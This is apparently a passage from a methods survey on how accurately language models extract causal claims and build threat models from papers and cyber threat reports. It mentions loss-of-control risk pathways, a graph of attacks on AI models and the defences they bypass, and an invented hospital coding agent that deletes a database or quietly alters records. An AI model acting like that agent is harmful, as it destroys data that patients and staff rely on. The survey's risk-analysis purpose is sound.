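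These figures are weak evidence of accuracy because the same model chose the quotes and produced both lists. If it overlooked a claim when choosing quotes, the claim is missing from the reference and the omission doesn't lower recall. If it misread a quote the same way twice, the error counts as a match. Garg and Fetzer state that this is a test of self-consistency. The test also stops at three appearances, so it doesn't evaluate their actual rule of four out of nine, and the strictest level covers fewer than half as many cases as the loosest.

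The closest thing to an outside check on the links was a comparison with an expert's list of natural experiments in economics, which gives the cause and effect in each study. For 491 papers, the model's causes had an average text similarity of 0.17 to the listed causes, compared with 0.006 for randomly paired papers. The model's causes were evidently on the right subject, but it is harder to tell whether its links were right, because a low score may only mean that the expert used different words.

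### Human labels and rare designs

For research methods, Garg and Fetzer had reference labels that other economists had assigned by hand to 285 of the papers in the four-of-nine dataset. The counts in this table are calculated from the published scores.

| Design | Papers using it | Papers the model flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 87 | 80 | 59 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
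| Regression discontinuity | 40 | 41 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Instrumental variables | 118 | 68 | 63 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

The three F1 scores are similar, between 0.68 and 0.74, but the model's counts differ greatly in accuracy. For regression discontinuity, 11 false alarms and 10 misses almost cancel out, so the count is only one too high even though a quarter of the individual labels are wrong. For instrumental variables, the model is nearly always right when it flags a paper, but it misses so many that its count is 42% too low. A reviewer could use these labels to find examples of the method, but they would badly understate how common it is.

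Randomized trials did far worse. In single runs, precision was between 0.01 and 0.03. The human labels included only two trials among roughly 290 papers, and the model typically flagged about 65. As with the medical passages in PubMedCausal, part of the explanation is the base rate, the share of papers that really belong to the category:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

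Suppose the model finds every trial and wrongly flags 23% of the other papers. With a base rate of 0.7%, precision is 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.993 × 0.23) = 0.03. If the base rate were 41%, as it is for instrumental variables, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.75.

The base rate explains only part of the low precision, because the false alarm rate was also high, at 23% compared with 3% for instrumental variables. At 3%, the model would have wrongly flagged about nine papers, and precision could have reached 0.18. The categories may also differ, since Garg and Fetzer's rule groups trials with other experiments, and the people who made the labels may have used a narrower definition.

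Errors like these can distort trends as well as totals. The model labeled 1.3% of papers from 1980 and 2.5% of papers from 2023 as using regression discontinuity. Economists hardly used the design before the late 1990s, so many of the early cases are probably false positives, and the true increase may be much steeper than the published one.

### Expert reviewers on 180 full articles

Human reviewers also disagree about methods, so a fair test has to score them too. In *Large Language Models for Full-Text Methods Assessment*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) scored both language models and human reviewers on 180 psychology and psychiatry articles that used mediation analysis. This method estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, for example how much of a therapy's effect on depression comes from improving sleep. The causal conclusion depends on several assumptions,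 including that sleep improved before the depression lifted and that nothing else explains both changes.

Two experts from a panel of seven had independently answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each article, such as whether the researchers had assigned the treatment at random. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final answers. Zhang and colleagues scored the models' answers and the experts' first answers against these final answers.

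| Coder | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 88.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 87.5% | 0.64 |
| Best expert | 97.7% | 0.89 |

Two OpenAI reasoning models did about as well as a typical expert. This result is stronger than it looks, because the comparison favours the experts. Whenever the two reviewers of an article agreed, their answer became the reference and both were automatically scored as correct. The models scored higher on F1 mainly because the experts often overlooked rare features. The best expert still did far better than any model, and a review team might reasonably aim for that standard.

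The averages also hide large differences between questions. All the models came close to the best expert at judging whether the treatment was random, and even GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of at least 0.91. Garg and Fetzer used GPT-4o-mini, so its very low precision on economics trials probably doesn't mean that it can't recognize a randomized study. However, it was right as little as 34% of the time about whether the mediator came before the outcome, while GPT-5 and o3 did well on the questions about timing. No model's precision exceeded 0.30 on whether researchers had controlled for other variables that the treatment might have affected, compared with 0.89 for the best expert.

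Many of the errors came from wording that suggests a rigorous method. GPT-5 read "In two experiments, we investigated the effect of social distance" as evidence of random assignment, although the same people had taken part in every condition. It made the same mistake with an article that took its data from a randomized trial but analysed only measurements taken before treatment began. Models also credited articles with establishing the order of events when the authors had written that the order "remains to be ascertained through a longitudinal design". Part of the problem was the instructions. Explaining in the prompt what counts as a causal mediation method raised F1 on that question by 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for o3, but explanations did little for most of the other models.

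Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models struggle with long articles. The 20% of articles that models coded most accurately averaged 623 words, and the 20% they coded least accurately averaged 3,089. But 623 words is much too short for a full journal article, so the software that converted the PDFs may have lost a lot of text. A model that sees little of an article will tend to answer "no", and that answer is usually right for rare features. The finding may therefore reflect missing text more than difficulty with long articles.

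### How strongly interpretability papers word their claims

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, often hoping to make them safer. They can experiment directly on the models, so they rarely need an economist's research designs, but they also have to judge whether their evidence is strong enough for their claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had language models code 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a three-level scale, once for the method and once for the wording.

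| Level | Example of a method | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a small classifier to read a concept from a model's internal activity | "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Switching off a component and measuring what changes | "causally affects" |
| Counterfactual | Showing that no other mechanism would produce the behaviour | "encodes", "the circuit" |

A claim may be too strong if its wording implies a higher level of evidence than its method provides. For example, switching off a group of components may show that they affect an answer, but calling them "the circuit" suggests that no other group could produce it.

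Claude Opus 4.5 picked out the claims and coded them in an interactive session. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims with identical instructions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the strength of the wording. All seven gave the same code for the method on 70% of the claims, but for the strength of the wording on only 34%. Because every model received the same list of claims, the study doesn't test whether a model can find them in a paper.

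Even with this level of agreement, the estimated share of claims worded too strongly ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large). The estimate from Opus 4.5 was 54% in the interactive session and 42% when it worked from the fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues report "roughly half" and say that the figure should not count as evidence that the field's findings are unreliable.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the codebook. It puts "encodes" at the highest level, but in the same paper, Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers writing up their results puts "X encodes Y" at the lowest. If a researcher trains a classifier and writes that the model "encodes" a concept, the claim is two levels too strong by the codebook but at the right level by the checklist. The codebook also treats "may encode" the same as "encodes", so hedging doesn't lower a claim's level.

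Human checking was limited. The researchers defined the three levels and reviewed the reasoning behind the codings of five example papers, which all the models then received as guidance. They also set up a check of 43 claims from 12 papers against the original texts. Of these, 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors concerned where in the paper a claim appeared. But nobody coded a sample of the claims without seeing the models' answers, so the study has no F1 score against human coders and no measure of agreement between human coders. Joshi and colleagues call the agreement between models a "consistency check" and warn that shared training data could inflate it.

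The trained readers who rated causal wording in health research had an alpha of only 0.29, but that doesn't mean models are better at the task. Those readers had to judge what a sentence implied, while the models had a table that assigned common verbs to levels, which makes any coder more consistent. The API calls cost about $139, but with only 186 claims, two people could have coded them all and given the field a much more useful baseline.

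### A map of attacks and defences

*A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) describes a larger map, extracted from 780 papers, of links between attacks on AI models and defences against them. People have judged its accuracy to some extent. The extractor can use only a fixed list of factor types and relations, such as "mitigates" and "bypasses". It accepts a link only if a sentence in the same paper supports it, and it stores that sentence with the link. If one paper reports that a defence stops an attack and another reports that the attack gets around it, the map keeps both claims.

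Experts judged 600 candidate links. The extractor's precision was 0.92 and its F1 was 0.84, which implies a recall of 0.77. This is good evidence that most of the links it extracts are sound. True recall may be lower, because this figure leaves out claims that were never among the candidates. The extractor's elaborate procedure added little to F1, since an existing method that prompts a model for structured output reached 0.83. Older extraction programs trailed by 0.19 to 0.36.

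The developers use the graph to look for gaps in the research. For 73% of the attacks, it contains at least one defence that a paper claims will work and no other paper disputes. In random graphs with the same types of factors, the figure is between 56% and 60%, so much of the 73% comes from how many attacks and defences there are. An uncontested defence may work well, or nobody may have tried to break it yet.

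### Models that agree can both be wrong

Expert judgement is expensive, so developers often report how closely two models agree instead. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for a collection of 744 social science studies of real policies. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro separately extracted seven pieces of information from the papers. They agreed on the research design in 96% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.93), on the main cause in 92% (0.83) and on the outcome in 83% (0.66). These percentages are consistent with a sample of 83 papers.

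When two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong if there is a single right answer. If they disagree on 17% of outcomes, their average error rate is therefore at least 8.5%. But their agreement doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate. Both models could name the same wrong outcome in another 20% of papers without lowering the kappa.

Shi and colleagues describe an error that two models could easily share. Their automated pipeline read a study of government support for rural grocery stores and correctly reported that support made the stores more likely to survive. But it recorded the effect size as "not available" because it had failed to read the tables. Experts found the estimates in the tables and added them. Two models working from the same badly converted PDF would probably have agreed on "not available". Shi and colleagues therefore had experts review every study before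 including it.

Agreement on what a paper did also doesn't show that a model could have planned the study. GPT-5.1 scored only 0.49 on choosing the type of design when it had to propose a study design for a policy without seeing the paper.

### Correcting a count with human coding

A reviewer who wants a total rather than a list of causal links can adjust for the model's errors. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend having people code a small random sample, measuring the model's error on it, and subtracting that error from the model's result for the whole collection.

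Suppose a model codes 100,000 passages and calls 30% of them causal. People then code a random 400 of the same passages. The model calls 32% of this sample causal, and the people call 25% causal. The model's count is 7 points too high in the sample, so the reviewer takes 7 points off the overall figure:

corrected share = 30% − (32% − 25%) = 23%

The human figure of 25% would also be a fair estimate, but the corrected figure accounts for a difference between the sample and the whole collection. The model flagged a slightly larger share of passages in the sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more causal passages than usual.

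How much the model helps depends on how often it disagrees with the people. These invented counts match the percentages above:

| | People: causal | People: not causal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: causal | 88 | 40 | 128 |
| Model: not causal | 12 | 260 | 272 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The corrected estimate of 23% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, while the human sample alone would give 25% with a margin of about 4.2 points. To reach 3.5 points without the model, people would have to code about 600 passages instead of 400, so the model provides a useful but modest reduction in work. If the model and the people disagreed on more than about 19% of the passages, instead of 13%, this simple correction would be less precise than using the human sample alone. Two trained people disagreed on 16% of the requirements sentences, so the gain may often be small for causal claims.

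Ludwig and colleagues tested the method by estimating how the topics of bills in the United States Congress relate to facts about their sponsors, such as party. They started with 10,000 bills whose topics trained annotators had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 of these, had four OpenAI models label the topics, and used the human labels for only 250 bills to correct the results. Without correction, most of the estimates were substantially biased, and they varied a great deal with the model and the prompt. The corrected estimates were reliably unbiased and, on average, more precise than estimates from the human labels alone. The results were similar with 125 human labels. However, bill topics are probably easier to label than causal claims, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that 125 or 250 labels will be enough.

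### What the human-coded sample must be like

The sample has to be drawn at random from the collection under review. Sentences from an existing benchmark are unsuitable because a model that overcounts by 7 points in news reports may undercount in safety papers. Passages that the model flagged are also unsuitable because they contain none of the claims it missed. According to slides for a 2026 lecture at the NBER, an American economics research organization, researchers without a suitably random sample need stronger assumptions about the model or the data.

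A simple random sample is inefficient for rare claims. If 0.7% of papers report a trial, a sample of 250 will contain about two. The reviewer can instead sample a larger share of the papers the model flagged than of the rest, as long as both samples are random and each paper is weighted to correct for its chance of selection. The reviewer still needs some unflagged papers to estimate how many trials the model missed.

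Comparing groups or years requires enough human coding in each to estimate the model's error there. Suppose the model overcounts causal passages by 7 points in recent papers and is correct on average in old ones. Subtracting the same average error from every year corrects the overall level but leaves a false 7-point rise. This would be a concern in the economics project, where papers from 1980 and 2020 describe their methods in different terms.

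Human coders should code the sampled passages from scratch, using the same codebook as the model and without seeing its answers. For a causal map, they should record every link in each sampled passage, not just check the model's links. The reviewer also has to use the same model and instructions for the sample as for everything else. When the set-up changed, Opus 4.5's two answers to the same question about interpretability papers differed by 12 points.

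The correction also carries over any errors in the human coding. Ludwig and colleagues assume that the concept can be measured in a way the researcher would trust, and would use if it were affordable. For causal claims, two trained coders may differ by several percentage points. If one calls 25% of the sample causal and the other 29%, the corrected estimates are 23% and 27%, and the reviewer should report both or explain how the coders settled their differences. Coding more passages narrows the margin of error around each estimate but doesn't reduce the disagreement between the coders.

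Even a perfect correction applies only to the total. It doesn't identify which of the 30,000 passages the model labeled causal are false positives, or remove any arrows from a map. A reviewer who wants to rely on a particular link still has to read the passage it came from.

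## Building threat models from text automatically

A threat model is an account of the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. In an invented example, a hospital gives an AI coding agent access to its live systems, the agent deletes the wrong database, staff lose access to patient records, doctors delay treatments, and patients come to harm. Someone who knows the whole chain can look for the best place to break it, for example by keeping backups that the agent can't reach.

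A threat model resembles a causal map whose arrows all lead towards a harm. A language model could help draft one by extracting chains of causes, within minutes, from the many papers on how AI might cause harm, but those chains may not meet all the requirements of a threat model. Every link from the first cause to the harm has to hold, and a threat model often needs probabilities as well as arrows. Its users also want to know whether the events could really happen, which extraction can't establish because it only records what the papers say.

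### Pathways built by hand

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, built threat models by hand for six risks: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps in an example scenario. Where this fits the risk, Chin treats a capability of an AI model as the hazard, because the same capability can be used for good or harm. Chin acknowledges that choosing which of several contributing causes to call the hazard is partly subjective, so two people could start the same pathway in different places.

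Chin prefers the term "risk pathway model" because "threat model" suggests an attacker, and some AI risks don't involve one. The hospital example doesn't either, but people in AI safety use "threat model" loosely enough to cover it.

Other teams get the steps from experts. SaferAI took the structure of its cybersecurity risk model from expert workshops rather than from text, according to *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026). Unlike a coder working from a finished document, experts in a workshop can add a step that nobody has published, drop one that is out of date, and explain what they mean by a vague one. Workshops are slow, though, and they cover only the scenarios that the participants think of.

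### From an argument to a probability network

The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* presents *AMTAIR*, a system that uses GPT-4 and Claude to turn written arguments about AI risk into Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a causal map without loops in which each factor has a probability for every combination of values its direct causes can take, so a factor with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities.

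The system first uses a language model to list the factors and arrange them under the outcomes they influence. A program then turns this structure into questions, such as how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains and the sprinkler is off, and a language model answers them. In the main demonstration, the system turned Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe into a network of 23 factors and 29 links. Even if every factor has only two states, such a network needs at least 59 probabilities, far more than most authors state.

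The missing numbers probably don't come from the text. The published prompt for the second stage is an instruction to "estimate" the probabilities, and it includes the questions and the extracted structure but not the source document. Unless the document was still in the conversation, the answers are the model's own estimates.

The thesis's simplest example has the same problem. Its input is three sentences about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, with no numbers. The output gives a 20% chance of rain and a 1% chance that the sprinkler runs when it rains, although the text says only that people "usually don't" run it then. These are the usual values in this well-known teaching example, so they were probably copied from it or remembered from training.

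The output also contains a mistake that a simple check would have caught. It gives the sprinkler a 40% chance of running on dry days, so the overall chance that it runs should be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.32. The table gives 0.45 for the sprinkler and 0.32 for wet grass, apparently because the two figures were swapped.

### What the two human codings show

Two people experienced in formal logic and argument analysis independently coded a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk. According to the thesis, they agreed almost perfectly on the core factors and their relationships, but their conditional probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Each coder took four to six hours, while AMTAIR processed the paper in under two minutes.

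The thesis doesn't report how many links the two people shared, so their agreement is hard to compare with that of other coders. People also agree more easily on the core of a paper than on its details. In the comparison on Carlsmith's argument, for example, some people included minor influences and others did not.

More importantly, agreement between two people doesn't show that the system agrees with either of them. The thesis reports no precision or recall for AMTAIR and leaves full validation to future work. It mentions 80% of human accuracy only as a supposition, to argue that the speed would still make the system worthwhile. It also says that AMTAIR's probabilities for Carlsmith's argument fell within the range of expert interpretations, but this is weak evidence of accuracy if that range is close to 30 points wide.

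The timings are more informative, but they exclude the time a person would need to check the output. If checking took an hour, the system would still save most of the work, but the speedup would be about fivefold rather than more than a hundredfold.

### Numbers read from "likely" and "may"

According to the thesis, reasonable readers might interpret Carlsmith's "likely" as a probability from 0.7 to 0.8, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" as one from 0.4 to 0.7.

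Such differences grow quickly along a chain. Suppose two people draw the same five links, and the author has written "may" at each one. If the first reader takes "may" to mean 0.4 and the second takes it to mean 0.7, the whole chain has a probability of 0.4⁵ = 0.01 for the first and 0.7⁵ = 0.17 for the second. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of 16 even though they agree about the structure. Someone who reads one "may" as 0.7 will probably read the next one the same way, so the differences are unlikely to cancel out, as they partly would if each reader were sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

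Sometimes there is no number to extract. A writer can use "may" to say that something is possible without having any view on how likely it is. It can also express doubt about whether one thing influences another at all, which is different from saying that the effect follows the cause 40% of the time. The network also needs the probability of the effect when the cause is absent, which writers seldom mention.

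A safer approach would be to record the author's word along with a numerical range. The analyst could then calculate the result at both ends of the range and see whether the choice of safeguard changes. If it does, the decision depends on a number that the author did not give.

### A pipeline from a weekend hackathon

Marx built a more automated pipeline in April 2026 at a hackathon organised by the AI safety group Apart Research. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote nearly all of the program and extracted the chains. The demonstration used a policy report on biological threats, but the method would work on any document about risk.

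Claude Code first reads the document and writes separate chains, each running from one source of risk, through one to five intermediate factors, to one harm. The program then looks for pairs of factors with similar names in different chains. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap Google model, proposes a shared name for each pair and scores how well the name fits both factors on a scale from 0 to 10. The program merges pairs that score at least 8, unless merging them would create a loop.

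Next, the same Gemini model gives a low, middle and high estimate for the probability of each factor, and for the damage from each harm in dollars. A simulation draws values from these estimates many times and follows the effects through the network. Marx uses the network to rank the factors in three ways:

| Ranking | What puts a factor near the top |
|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | Many of the shortest routes between other factors pass through it |
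| Birnbaum importance | Expected harm is much higher when the factor is present than when it is absent |
| Value of information | Learning more about the factor could change which safeguard is best |

The last ranking is the most useful for deciding what to test. Suppose the hospital can afford either human approval of every deletion or better backups. With human approval, the expected damage is $10 million. With backups, it is $4 million if they work and $14 million if they don't, and the hospital thinks these are equally likely. Backups look slightly better, with an average of $9 million. If the hospital could find out first whether the backups work, it would choose them if they do and human approval otherwise, which lowers the average to $7 million. Finding out is therefore worth up to $2 million.

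In Marx's pipeline, a language model produces all the numbers in this calculation. The ranking shows which of the model's guesses affect the result most, which is useful only if the chains and guesses are reasonable. Marx writes in a footnote that he is not an expert on biological risk and could not judge the quality of the extracted chains, and he advises against basing decisions on the results. He did not compare the chains with a human coding.

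The design also limits what the network can represent. Each factor has one probability that applies whenever any of its causes is present. In the hospital, staff lose the records only if the agent deletes the database and the backups also fail, but the pipeline would treat either event alone as enough. Neither Marx's network nor AMTAIR's can contain feedback loops, although Chin points out that some AI risks come from feedback and from small failures that combine.

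Marx tested the merging step on 50 pairs of factors that meant the same thing and 50 that didn't. The checker accepted 74% of the correct mergers and 16% of the false ones. If only one in five of the pairs it checked in practice were true matches, nearly half of the mergers it accepted would be wrong. Each false merger can join the start of one chain to the end of another, creating a route that isn't in the document. It also makes the merged factor look more central than it is.

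The extraction can't be repeated exactly because Claude Code worked in an interactive session. The models' safety filters also repeatedly blocked the prompts, so Marx warns that the pipeline may underrepresent the risks that trigger the filters, which could well include some of the most serious ones.

### Evidence from cyber threat reports

Security companies publish detailed reports on cyberattacks, and analysts routinely extract from them who attacked, how they got in and what they did next. Researchers can use the analysts' work as human labels for a task close to threat modelling. The reports describe attacks that have already happened, so they should be easier to code than arguments about future AI.

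*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 full reports averaging about 3,000 words. The table gives the range of scores for the three models given instructions but no worked examples.

| Information extracted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the attacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
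| Group and starting date of the campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Software vulnerabilities exploited | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| How the attackers got in | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

The models were best at finding a name and worst at avoiding false answers about the method of entry, even though they could choose it from a short list. Mezzi and colleagues attribute the errors to irrelevant details in the reports. A report on one attack often mentions what the same group did elsewhere, or other groups that used the same method, and the models confused these details with those of the attack itself.

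The models got most of their correct answers by reading the reports. When Mezzi and colleagues withheld the reports and asked the models to name the vulnerabilities a group had exploited, recall was at most 0.17, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 with the reports. The questions were not identical, but the gap is too large for memory to explain most of the higher recall.

Scores are much lower when models have to identify the individual techniques in an attack. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used articles and labels from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. GPT-4o and o3-mini extracted concrete traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, with a precision of 0.82 to 0.85. When they had to match techniques to a standard catalogue called ATT&CK, precision was 0.28 to 0.35 and recall was 0.18 to 0.23.

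*Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) describes a system that found more of the techniques, with a recall of 0.46 on 105 reports, but its precision was only 0.19. It listed about 24 techniques per report, and roughly 19 of them were wrong. An older program without a language model had the same precision but a recall of 0.16.

Some of these errors matter less for a threat model than for a catalogue. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) found that up to a third of wrong labels confused techniques that have similar descriptions. A broad step in a threat model might cover both techniques. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), a language model did worse on longer reports, with an F1 of 0.77 on short reports and 0.61 on those of about 400 to 2,000 words.

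#### Consistent scores and repeated errors

Mezzi and colleagues also gave each model the same reports ten times, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. For extraction, the intervals around the scores were never more than 0.02 wide, so by that measure the models were quite consistent, although Mezzi and colleagues call them inconsistent. An analyst could still get a different answer about a particular report, because individual answers can change while the average score stays the same.

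Scores can be stable even when the same mistakes recur. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gives an example from automatically generated records of how malicious programs behave.

Analysts labeled one technique in 21 of the records, and all three models tested missed it. For ten other techniques, every model both missed real cases and reported false ones. Adding a second or third model would do little to correct errors like these.

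#### Joining the steps

Most of these tests score lists of techniques, but a threat model also has to connect them. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Extracting Reachable Attack Chains from Cyber Threat Intelligence*, come closest to testing whole chains. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to record what must be true before each step of an attack and what becomes true after it. A program then joins two steps only if the first produces a condition that the second needs, which is stricter than matching the names of factors.

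Across 20 reports with 334 labelled steps, the system fully recovered 300 steps, partly recovered 32 and missed two. Its average coverage was 94.9%, counting partial matches as half. It was less accurate on the conditions that connect the steps, with an average F1 of 0.81. The coverage figure may be too high. GPT-5.5 drafted the list of correct steps, which Claude Opus 4.8 and people then checked, so a step that the models tend to overlook could easily be missing from the list.

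In 19 of the 20 reports, the program found a route from the starting conditions to the attackers' goal. These connected chains may still be wrong, because one stage of the system repairs broken connections, and Hou and colleagues chose the starting conditions to fit each report.

For example, one report summarised several separate campaigns that broke in by different methods, and the system gave the victims' computers in all of them the same name. The program could then use the result of a step in one campaign to satisfy a condition in another. It therefore produced attack routes that combined real steps from different campaigns, although the report never describes those steps as a single attack. A coder checking one step at a time would have approved them all.

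### How errors add up along a chain

If each link in a chain of n links is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. The table uses 0.85 for the chance that an extracted link is right, which is close to GPT-4's result in the interview validation study. For the chance of finding a link, it uses 0.6, close to the System Dynamics Bot's result on published diagrams. Marx's chains have two to six links.

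| Links in the chain | All right, if each is right with probability 0.85 | All found, if each is found with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 36% |
| 5 | 44% | 8% |
| 6 | 38% | 5% |

So a five-link chain is entirely correct less than half the time, even though most of its links are correct. A person can often fix a chain with one wrong link, but it is much harder to add a chain that the model missed entirely.

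Real errors are rarely independent, which usually makes complete chains more common than in the table. Suppose half of the chains come from clear documents, where the model finds 90% of the links, and half from confusing ones, where it finds 30%. The average is still 60%, but the model now finds 59% of the five-link chains in the clear documents and 0.2% of those in the confusing ones, or about 30% overall instead of 8%. Running the model again will recover few of the chains missing from the confusing documents if it misreads the same passages each time.

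When a document describes several routes to a harm, a model is more likely to find at least one of them but less likely to find them all. If there are three separate five-link routes and the model finds each with a probability of 8%, it has about a 22% chance of finding at least one and a 0.05% chance of finding all three. Routes that share links tend to be found or missed together, because one missed link can remove several routes.

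Haque and colleagues pooled the techniques extracted from different reports on the same cyberattack campaign, which raised F1 by about 26% compared with single reports. Most of the 29 methods they tested stopped improving after five to 15 reports. Joining chains of steps from different documents is riskier than pooling techniques, because each extra document gives the program more chances to connect steps that don't belong together.

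### Why a missed path may cost more

Suppose the hospital's coding agent has a 5% chance each year of harming patients by deleting records, and there is an independent 5% chance that someone steals the agent's password and locks the records. The chance of at least one happening in a year is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. If the threat model includes only the first route, the hospital may require human approval for deletions and believe it has solved the problem, even though the 5% risk from a stolen password remains.

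A false route usually does less harm than a missed one, because an analyst can check the quotation behind it and reject it. At worst, the hospital pays for a safeguard it didn't need. Haque and colleagues measured the effect of omissions in cybersecurity, where missing a technique can also mean missing a defence. Even the best method covered only 77.1% of the safeguards needed for the correct list of techniques.

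An analyst who has to reject 19 of every 24 suggested routes as false will probably start to skim. False routes can also draw money away from real dangers, especially if a ranking puts them near the top. The right balance between precision and recall depends on how long a link takes to check and how bad a missed harm would be.

Some safeguards work even against routes missing from the threat model. Offline backups would help the hospital recover its records whether the agent deleted them or a thief locked them. This is a good reason to look for steps that many routes share, as in Marx's first ranking. But a missed route can make a safeguard look better than it is. If the agent quietly changed the records over several months, the backups would contain the same errors.
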